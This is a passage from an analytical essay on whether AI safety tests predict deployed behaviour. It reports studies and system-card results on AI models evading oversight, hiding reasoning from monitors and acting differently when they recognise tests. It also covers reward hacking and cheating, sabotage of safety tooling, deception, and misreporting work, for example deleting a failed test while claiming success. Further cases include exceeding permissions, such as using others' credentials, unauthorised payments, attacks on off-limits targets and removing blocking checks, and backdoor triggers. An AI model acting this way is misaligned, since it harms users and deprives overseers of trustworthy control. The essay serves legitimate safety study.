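A model can pass every test and misbehave later even without cryptography. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers models whose behaviour depends on a signal correlated with being tested, such as the style of the questions. Two models with different aims can be equally likely to produce any given set of test results, so the results show only that a model complies under the test conditions.

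To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro used ordinary fine-tuning on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model. The fine-tuned model complied perfectly when the prompt made clear that it was a test, but behaved differently when the prompt conveyed this indirectly. Santos-Grueiro deliberately built the model to behave this way, so the experiment doesn't show how often training produces such models by itself.

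The argument also has a limit. Any finite set of tests can fail to separate some pair of models, but a further test may separate them. Adding tests stops helping only if every test carries a signal that the model is being tested. Whether real tests carry this signal, and whether current models notice it, are questions for experiments, which a later section discusses.

Developers could try to remove the signal that lets a model distinguish tests from use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, proves a limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between the two settings. The limit depends on how much information about the setting reaches the internal representations behind the model's decisions. He then trained open models to make this information harder for simple probes to extract from a chosen layer. The training suppressed three kinds of planted misbehaviour,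 including writing insecure code in response to a trigger, without measurably reducing the models' usefulness. In some cases, however, probes could still find the signal after the misbehaviour had stopped, and stronger training sometimes brought the misbehaviour back. If the method worked reliably, developers could use test results to predict behaviour in use, but Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that it can remove the signal completely.

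### Limits in the tester's own perception

Developers often argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that behavioural tests cannot establish that the ability is absent unless the model cooperates. His theory starts from what the tester and the model can each distinguish.

A music teacher who can hear differences of a semitone but nothing smaller plays notes and asks a pupil to sing them back. If the pupil can't tell C from C sharp, he must respond to both in the same way, so the teacher will discover this if she plays both. But a pupil who can hear quarter-tones can round every note to the nearest semitone, and the teacher won't be able to tell him from someone whose ear is as coarse as hers.

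Mahran describes each agent as dividing the possible inputs into groups, where the agent can't tell apart the inputs within a group. If each of the model's groups fits inside one of the tester's, the model can ignore its finer distinctions and give any answer that the tester would accept. If the model groups together two inputs that the tester can tell apart, she will discover this once she tries both. A pass therefore shows that the model can make at least the distinctions tested, but it doesn't rule out finer ones.

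If a model perfectly imitates a weaker one, trying harder to draw out its abilities doesn't help. The tester needs a better judge who can tell the imitation from a model that really is weaker. Several judges together can do better than the best of them alone, but only if they notice different things. For the most capable models, a good enough judge may not exist.

The theory assumes that a deceptive model can work out how the tester perceives its answers and can compute whatever reply it needs. Real models might fail at either. Mahran also says that being able to draw a distinction is necessary for acting on it, but not sufficient. Still, a safety case that relies on a model's inability to do something needs evidence that the model was trying, and testers can't get this from the score alone.

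### Extrapolation that works

Worst-case theorems rule out certain guarantees, but they don't show that predictions from tests usually fail. Despite their doubts about very high reliability, Littlewood and Strigini report that engineers could often predict the failure rate of ordinary software accurately from its failures during testing. In some industrial projects, later use confirmed the predictions. The method worked for modest levels of reliability, and only when the test cases were statistically representative of real use.

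Language models allow a further improvement, because a tester can measure near misses. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, so she can estimate how likely a request was to produce a harmful one even if the model answered safely every time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues estimated the probability of an unwanted behaviour for each request in a sample and found that the highest probabilities rise predictably as the sample grows. They used this pattern to forecast rare behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry, across up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

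An invented example shows why this is possible. Let p be the highest probability of a harmful answer to any request in the sample, and suppose −ln p falls by 20% each time the sample grows tenfold.

| Requests | −ln p | Highest chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 1 in 485 million |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 10,000 | 12.8 | 1 in 360,000 |
| 10 million (forecast) | 6.6 | 1 in 700 |

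A tester who asked each of the first 10,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen no harmful answer. The near misses show that a company with ten million users should expect some requests far more dangerous than any in the sample. But the forecast is sensitive to the pattern. If the factor were 0.85 for the last three steps, the final figure would be about 1 in 2,600.

This goes well beyond the 3/n rule because the tester uses more information than a count of passes and failures. But she still needs requests from the right source, and the dangerous requests have to lie on the same curve as the rest. A model with a secret trigger could have ordinary probabilities on every request that lacks the trigger. The estimates from weights described earlier might eventually detect dangers that produce no near misses.

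### Forecasts that outsiders could check

The theorems and the successful forecasts are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. It is not yet known which assumptions hold for the models that companies release. Developers could help answer this by forecasting each model's failure rate in use, publishing the forecast before release, and letting outsiders compare it with the actual rate.

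Kaur proposes that before deciding whether to release a model, developers register the kinds of harm they are testing for, their sampling method, the rates they expect to detect and their decision criteria. They would also publish enough detail for others to weigh the results. This would be a considerable change, since in a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate for which the developer gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

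Suppose a developer forecasts one serious failure per million requests. After release, auditors examine ten million requests drawn at random from real use. If the forecast is right, they should find about 10 failures, and rarely fewer than 4 or more than 17. If they find 100, the forecast was about ten times too low, and they can check whether the extra failures came from requests unlike the tests.

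One accurate forecast would prove little, because the developer might have been lucky or the new model might have been very similar to the last. A series of accurate forecasts would be much stronger evidence, especially if it included models that had gained new tools or users. Repeated failures after such changes would support the view that test results apply only under the tested conditions.

Butler and Finelli would point out that the series would still provide little evidence about the rarest failures. Experiments at ordinary failure rates can show that a prediction method is wrong, but not that it stays right at rates too low to observe. Auditors would need about three billion requests without a catastrophe to confirm a forecast of less than one per billion, and they would probably discover a badly wrong forecast through a catastrophe.

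## Whether capability jumps and whether safety keeps up

Failure rates are hardest to forecast when a more capable model replaces the current one. People who expect safety to break down at that point usually claim both that capability rises abruptly and that good behaviour doesn't carry over when it rises. Either claim could be true without the other. A model could gain ability at a steady rate, lose a little honesty each month, and become dangerous without any jump in capability. Another could learn to break into computers almost overnight and still ask permission before doing so.

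### The measured record

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can do. It times skilled people on over a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs the model several times on each task and fits a curve,

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs and β sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks. The model's time horizon is h, the length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and reports that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

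Growth has sped up since then. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's revised figures, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, which means roughly tenfold growth in a year. The estimate depends on where the trend line starts. Dror Poleg, who charts METR's results, gives a doubling time of 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023.

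The best models have now reached the limit of METR's tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since 8 May 2026, the day METR listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. This measure therefore can't show whether capability jumped in the months that followed. *How to game the METR plot* also argues that the method makes the trend look smooth, because once METR assumes the curve above, a new model that solves one more task will almost certainly land near the line.

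Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines more than three dozen benchmarks into a single index, using at least four for each model. The best score has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. For scale, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that progress accelerated by 90 per cent in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

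Individual releases were less even than the line suggests. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, beat the previous best score by 6.6 points in September 2024, and o1 added another 6 in December. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year, so this was about two years' growth in three months, with a few points of measurement error. From then until June 2026, no new record beat the previous one by much more than 3 points.

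Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much more sharply. The benchmark consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out by trial and error what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, scored 7.8 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent later that month. On 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes this as "a noticeable step-function change".

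Those scores come from comparable harnesses. A harness is the program that passes observations and moves between the game and the model, and it can greatly affect the score. Astra scored 99.9 per cent in a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for keeping hidden reasoning between moves and condensing long histories, and 96.7 per cent there even with its reasoning switched off. Sol's 7.8 per cent, which news reports often compared with Astra's 99.9, came from the standard harness, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol's score also roughly tripled with the same kind of help.

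Part of an apparent jump in capability can therefore come from how the test is set up, and giving a released model a better memory may produce a similar jump.

### How a steady average hides sudden changes

Sol and Claude Opus 5 have almost the same score on Epoch's index, at 161.1 and 161.6, but Opus 5 scored nearly four times as high on ARC-AGI-3. On a set of research-level mathematics problems, Sol scored 83 per cent and Opus 5 scored 73 per cent.

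An index can rise smoothly even if every ability in it appears suddenly. Suppose it averages 40 abilities, each either present or absent, and the best models gain one a month. The index then rises in a straight line by 2.5 points a month, but nobody can tell from the line whether the next ability will be harmless or dangerous. METR's results somewhat resemble this pattern. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

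OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, contains a more worrying example. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite, Sol scored 60.9 and Astra 61.2. On a test of turning software flaws from the previous three months into working attacks, Sol scored 5.5 per cent and Astra 39.0 per cent. A developer who had promised to take only small steps, as measured by the index, would have counted the move from Sol to Astra as a negligible one.

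Researchers argued about sudden abilities in 2022 and 2023. Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, had collected abilities that were absent in small language models and present in larger ones, such as adding three-digit numbers. They called these abilities emergent and said that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had produced many of the jumps. If a task takes L steps, each of which goes right with probability p, and only a perfect answer counts, then

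chance of success = p^L

The table shows this for a task of 20 steps, with the error rate per step halving each time.

| Errors per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.004% |
| 20% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 2.5% | 60% |

Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92 per cent of the reported jumps in capability on one large collection of tests appeared under just two strict scoring rules. The curves they re-examined were much smoother when the scoring gave partial credit.

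Someone who measures p can therefore sometimes forecast a jump, but the jump can still be harmful. If a break-in needs 20 steps, the network's owner cares about the right-hand column.

### The sharp left turn

So dangerous abilities can arrive quickly even when overall progress is steady. In a 2022 essay on whether safety fails when this happens, Nate Soares predicted that at some point an AI system's capabilities would generalise to many new fields while its alignment did not. He called this the "sharp left turn".

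His main reason is that reality corrects mistaken beliefs in every field. A system that is wrong about how bridges carry weight will build bridges that fall down, whatever its goals. Habits of reasoning that work in a few fields should therefore work in many others. Nothing corrects a mistaken goal in the same way. A system whose goal is to win approval can build a bridge just as well as one whose goal is to help people, and the difference may not show until the system has to choose between the two.

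Soares uses human evolution as an example. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and it produced the intelligence that eventually let some of them reach the Moon. But people never adopted the goal of leaving as many descendants as possible. They use contraception even though they understand how reproduction works.

Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind restated the argument later that year as three claims that evidence could support or undermine. The first is that capabilities will generalise to many fields the system wasn't trained in. The second is that alignment methods that worked before will fail during this transition. The third is that people won't be able to intervene, because they either notice too late or can't find a new method in time. They treated as optional the claims that capabilities generalise all at once or in an abrupt transition, so the danger they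 describe does not require a jump.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope criticized the evolutionary example in 2023. Evolution shaped the brain's learning rules by selecting genes, and each brain then learned for itself. For most of prehistory, nearly everything a person learned died with them. Once culture removed this bottleneck, knowledge accumulated far faster than genes could change. Pope argued that AI training has no such bottleneck, since developers adjust a network's weights directly and already train it on humanity's accumulated writing. He allowed that capability might surge if AI systems began to do AI research or seek out their own training data.

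He also denied that contraception shows a trained goal failing in new surroundings. A modern person's brain is a new learner that got its values from experience in the modern world, whereas a released AI model is the same network that the developers trained.

In 2024, the AI researcher Beren Millidge reached the opposite conclusion to Soares. He argued that alignment should generalise further than capabilities because judging whether an outcome is good is usually easier than bringing it about. Language models also learn a great deal about human values from text before they can do much in the world.

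Pope's criticism badly weakens the analogy with evolution. It weakens the argument about feedback less, because that argument doesn't depend on evolution. But the feedback argument matters only if training leaves a system's goals open to more than one interpretation, and researchers can test how often that happens.

### Experiments on how goals generalise

Langosco and colleagues showed in 2022 that an agent can keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal when its surroundings change. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple computer game, by rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged monsters, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end. In training, pursuing either goal had earned the same reward. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels reduced the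 problem. The agent gained no new ability between training and testing, so the experiment is better evidence about the effects of changed surroundings than about those of growing capability.

Betley and colleagues studied the effects of further training, which developers also use to add new skills. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as recommending violence or arguing that AI should enslave people, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 6 per cent on a wider set of questions that the researchers had chosen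 in advance.

The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples said they needed the flawed code for a security class. The model had apparently responded to what the code implied about the assistant's character. The researchers also trained a version that gave misaligned answers only when a request contained a trigger phrase, so ordinary tests would have missed the change.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues soon produced misalignment rates of up to 40 per cent by training models on bad medical advice and similar texts. They found the effect in a model with only half a billion weights, so it doesn't require great capability. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues traced it to internal features, including one that was active when the model imitated morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned one behave better. Training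 on a few hundred good examples restored alignment.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect in late 2025 using real training tasks rather than flawed code supplied for an experiment. They first gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own production training that it could cheat on. As it learned to cheat, it also became more likely to deceive and to sabotage. When asked to work on a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12 per cent of the time. Standard safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned in some tasks that required it to act. Telling it during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks worked better. It still cheated, but misalignment elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

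These experiments support Soares in one respect, because they show that a little further training on one subject can undo good behaviour on unrelated ones. But if bad habits spread this way, good habits may too, and the quick repair at OpenAI suggests that they do. Yudkowsky hadn't predicted the result, and for roughly this reason he thought it might be the best AI news of the year so far.

### Successive models compared

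Released models are the other source of evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with the less capable Sol. The first four tests in the table were run with the production safeguards switched off.

| What the model did | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a safety monitor's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or access limit | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits target planted in a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
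| Caused harm such as an unauthorised payment in office tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

OpenAI wrote the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so Astra can't have been trained on them. For the last row, OpenAI took real requests from its own staff, let each model write the next turn, and had a monitor judge the results. A gap as large as 73 to 34 would rarely arise by chance if the flags were independent. But Astra searched for login credentials more often than Sol, and it recognised more of the tests as tests.

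Greater capability does not reliably bring better or worse behaviour. OpenAI's three versions of GPT-5.6, from least to most capable, had rates of 19.7 per cent (Luna), 13.5 per cent (Terra) and 18.8 per cent (Sol) in the office tasks. In hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 11.4 per cent and Sol 12.6 per cent, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.4 had 475 runs, and if the others had about as many, these differences could easily be due to chance. In OpenAI's tests of computer use, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did harm about half as often as Fable 5.

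Astra was worse than Sol in two respects. AISI reports that, in simulations, Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. In the version of this test described in Astra's system card, it attacked targets on the internet in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access. Astra had never touched the planted targets in OpenAI's test, so its good behaviour on one hacking test did not carry over to a quite similar one.

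Astra is also harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning, and Astra has more control over what it writes there. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. It can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and OpenAI found that the two changes went together. This is the clearest support so far for the second DeepMind claim, because a safety method that worked on earlier models works less well on a more capable one. But OpenAI noticed the decline before release, which counts against the third claim.

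OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it on 28 September. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the new model was better at complex tasks and less likely to leave them unfinished, but worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes carried on without permission or used outside services when that could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and misreported its actions in some tests.

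Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in how persistent a model should be. A model that gives up at the first obstacle is of little use, but one that pushes past every obstacle will also push past the ones people put there on purpose. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI still intends to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model and correct the behaviour through reinforcement learning. This suggests OpenAI blames the later stages of training. The news reports give neither a cause nor any failure rates, so outsiders can't compare the size of the setback with the gain in ability.

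Soares would draw the lesson that a modest upgrade undid part of an improvement OpenAI had announced the same month. Supporters of small steps can answer that tests revealed the problem and the company held the model back. In OpenAI's November comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra performed roughly as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. So far, alignment has improved between some models and worsened between others, and it has not consistently declined as capability has risen.

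### Forecasting the next model's alignment

Comparisons between released models can't show whether alignment carries over by itself, because developers change the safety training while raising capability. Astra may respect limits because it understands instructions better or because OpenAI trained it harder to do so. A developer could separate these explanations by training an aligned model further on difficult tasks with no additional safety training. If safety failures became more common as the model's abilities grew, developers would have to repeat or improve the safety training at every step.

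Developers could also fit a trend to earlier models' results on alignment measures and use it to forecast the next model's. On the office tasks, a straight line through the results for Luna, Terra and Sol, plotted against Epoch's index, is almost flat and forecasts a rate of about 15 per cent for a model five or six points more capable than Sol. Astra's rate was 3.4 per cent. Three models are far too few for a serious fit, but the error shows that a forecast based on capability alone leaves out something important, most likely the training.

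A better forecast would include the amount and type of safety training, and the developer would publish the forecast before training ended. It should cover old tests, so that results remain comparable, and new ones that outsiders write afterwards. It would also have to be more accurate than simply assuming that the next model will behave like the last. Small changes take many runs to detect. With a failure rate around 12 per cent, it takes about 16,600 runs per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of one percentage point.

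If Soares is right, the forecasts should be too optimistic when capability rises most, and several measures of alignment should worsen together. The forecasts should instead err in both directions, with little relation to the size of the capability gain, if Pope and Millidge are right. Results from a few model generations could favour one view, provided developers published the failures of models they decided not to release. GPT-6.1 Astra would be one of the most informative of these, and any published record that omits its failure rates will understate how often models fail.

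## Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in the open world

Even if developers published every test failure, including those of models they never released, the record would cover only behaviour in tests. Released models work under different conditions, which contributes to what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evaluation gap.

Many safety tests send one request and check whether the model refuses, but real users can pursue a harmful goal in stages. Business Standard describes an example from a paper that Anthropic published in November 2026, in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, and the aim is clear only from the whole conversation. Anthropic recommends using a second AI model as the user, so that the conversation can develop, and failing the tested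 model if it gives even one inappropriate answer.

Real tasks can also last much longer than tests. An agent that works for hours can take many steps that are harmless individually but together lead to an unacceptable outcome. After OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed, OpenAI began to monitor what a whole sequence of actions was leading to, as well as whether each action was allowed.

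In many tests, tools return invented replies, other agents are absent or scripted, and payments move no money. Developers can make tests more realistic by building better simulations, but it is harder to control whether the model believes it is in a test. Similarly, office workers who know that a fire alarm is a drill may leave calmly, and the safety officer learns little about what they would do in a fire.

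### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

The simplest way to find out whether a model can tell a test from real use is to ask it. In a 2025 study by researchers from the MATS training programme and Apollo Research, nine leading models judged 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports the scores on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools, where people scored 0.996. Ordinary chats were harder to judge, and even people scored only 0.81 on them. All the models guessed "test" too often. More recently, AISI found that every model in its study of research sabotage could reliably tell the test scenarios from real data when prompted.

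However, asking a model whether it is in a test suggests the idea to it, so these scores measure what it can recognise when asked. It may not think about tests at all during its work. Developers therefore also search its written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya at OpenAI, 2026) reports how often such remarks appeared while OpenAI trained o3 by reinforcement learning, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of runs with such a remark rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the training included no alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability.

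They also counted "metagaming", a broader habit of reasoning about graders or oversight that the scenario doesn't mention. It became more common on both kinds of test, even where the model's reasoning hadn't grown longer, so the increase wasn't simply a result of the model thinking more about everything.

How often a model thinks about the test depends on what is at stake. In one scenario, the testers told o3 that a score above a certain threshold would block its release, which gave it a reason to underperform. Signs of test awareness increased during training in this scenario, but not when the testers said that a score below the threshold would block release. The awareness rate in one test therefore does not reliably predict the rate in another.

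A falling rate of metagaming is also hard to interpret. In a test where o3 was under pressure to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9 per cent of runs late in reinforcement learning to 2.7 per cent in the released model, while falsification fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest for good reasons or had learned to keep quiet about the grader.

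There is other evidence that written reasoning leaves things out. *Section 4a*, an online summary of part of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that researchers found internal signs of rule-breaking and concealment even when the model's written reasoning contained no hint of either.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, warns that each generation of models recognises tests more easily, according to Infobae's news report on the document, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The clues include invented data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a reaction. A test environment that convinced one generation may look artificial to the next.

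### What a model does with the belief

Recognition matters only if it changes behaviour. Suppose that a test and real use differ only in how often the model believes someone is testing it. Then

failure rate in tests − failure rate in use = (awareness in tests − awareness in use) × (failure rate when aware − failure rate when unaware)

A model might believe it is being tested in 80 per cent of tests and 10 per cent of real cases, and fail 1 per cent of the time when it believes this and 5 per cent when it does not. It would then fail in 1.8 per cent of tests and 4.6 per cent of real cases. The gap would disappear if the model held this belief equally often in both settings, or if the belief made no difference to its failure rate.

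Developers could correct for the gap by looking only at runs in which the model didn't know it was being tested, if they could identify them. But if the model knew and didn't say so in half of the runs they picked, those runs would show a failure rate of 3 per cent instead of 5. Anthropic faced this problem in an audit in the summer of 2026. It chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model never mentioned an evaluation, but conceded that this was far from enough.

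In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research tested the second bracket directly. They had trained two models to reason about a set of anti-scheming rules before acting. According to OpenAI, the rate of covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini. The researchers then altered the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed signs of test awareness and rarer when they added them, The Decoder reports. Some of the roughly thirtyfold improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the test, and nobody knows how much of it would remain in real use.

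A newer experiment suggests that the effect varies greatly between models. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two of Anthropic's models a honeypot, a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent.

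On a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But it also cheated on a task whose grader had accidental flaws. peralice concluded that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 and cheats less mainly when the flaw is a planted trap. The work took only a couple of days and the conclusions are tentative, but if they hold, a better honeypot score can reflect better trap detection.

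### When models do better in real use

The most direct comparison so far of models' behaviour in tests and in real use is *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026). It compared six models in a test called "Respecting warnings" with the same models in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In both settings, an agent in the middle of a task came across a warning and had to decide whether to heed it. All six models did better in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, contrary to the usual fear that models behave well in tests and badly afterwards.

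The difference seems to depend on what the models thought the test was for. They mentioned an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs, depending on the model, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent in real use. Some guessed correctly that the testers wanted to see whether they would respect the warning, and these attempts succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. Others thought the test was about prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. An agent should ignore such instructions, so models that mistook the warning for an attack had a reason to disregard it. Only 22.8 per cent of these attempts succeeded, according to Infobae.

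Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the models were told. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and telling them the wrong one lowered it. Fable 5.2's result is compatible with these findings, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

This is encouraging for six models and one kind of decision, but it doesn't give developers a general way to correct test results. A wrong guess about the test makes a model look worse than it is, but a more capable model might guess correctly and look better than it is. The test cases also matched the real ones only approximately. By the formula above, mentions of an evaluation could explain the largest gap only if runs with such a mention succeeded at least 47 points less often than the rest. That would be a very large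 effect, so other differences between the two settings may have contributed.

The figures for awareness in real use also need careful interpretation. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01 per cent of a sample of OpenAI's internal Codex conversations. Hsu and Arnesen's much higher figures probably reflect their choice of cases, since a model might well mistake a warning in the middle of a task for a test.

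An experiment at Anthropic provides another reason tests might exaggerate the danger. Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts that the resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated and hacked in graded tasks but was no worse than the normal model on requests that didn't involve hacking or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to help with such requests by adding a prompt that said it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

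This differs from the emergent misalignment described in the last section, where bad habits spread to unrelated subjects. But companies also run automatic checks on the code that AI agents write for them, and such a model might treat those checks as it treats a benchmark.

Misbehaviour also occurs in real use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents. About 2 per cent contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2 per cent contained a severe case of misrepresenting success. One agent said it had converted a set of software tests to a new format, but it had deleted one that it failed to convert. The study has no matching test results for the agents, so it can't show whether testing would have predicted these rates, but the rates are high enough that someone could check.

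### How far to trust an alignment assessment

Before release, developers combine such tests into an overall judgement of whether a model is aligned. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 first describes what to expect given the model's training and experience with earlier models, then reports that the assessment found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. It also claims that the model could not undermine the assessment, partly because its reliability on complex tasks is limited. This reason weakens as models improve, even if their motives stay the same.

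Anthropic's August 2026 report was more cautious. According to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic thought its models might recognise evaluations more consistently, and understand their monitoring better, than its researchers believed. A better understanding of monitoring would weaken the evidence that the models can't exploit gaps in it. The company therefore wants some safety arguments that don't depend on realistic tests, such as arguments based on monitoring after release.

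Before using Claude Mythos Preview internally as an agent, Anthropic held a new 24-hour testing window in which specialists ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but the testing did not catch the model's most concerning behaviours (see *Section 4a*).

Outside tests have been more encouraging. AISI gave Anthropic's models opportunities to sabotage safety research. Neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 attempted sabotage unprompted, and both refused to help with safety work much less often than earlier models. Three earlier models had also shown no sabotage. But AISI warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it was confident of success, and that the tests might not catch this. Finding no sabotage is still evidence that a model doesn't sabotage work readily, and models that do would cause damage first.

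More realistic tests should help with both problems. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's automated auditors used real computer tools in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment. Some of the programming scenarios contained copies of Anthropic's own code and of real user sessions, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a page from the same online summary. OpenAI has direct evidence that realistic tests can help. It built tests from real incidents with its long-running model and found that improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in use.

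Training on such tests also creates the selection pressure that worries Bowman, and it may favour models that misbehave only when they think nobody is watching. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model that works with sensitive data and concludes that its actions are less likely to be logged. Such a model could behave well in most of the open world but misbehave where monitoring is weakest.

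OpenAI can also replay recent conversations with a new model to predict how often it will misbehave after release. OpenAI argues that a model is less likely to recognise a test when it is based on real use. But the company warned in a December publication that a model may notice inconsistent replies from the simulated tools, according to Infobae.

The third method in that publication is the adversarial audit, in which AI agents use a lot of computing power to search for failures. The agents found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated records without telling the user. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, a Japanese summary, notes that such an audit shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen.

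Some failures are too ordinary for testers to think of. A user at OpenAI told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent applied the instruction to security notifications as well and switched them off.

### When the test reached real systems

All these comparisons assume that a test stays inside its environment, but in 2026 several did not. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes how, by that summer, tests had affected real companies that had never agreed to take part.

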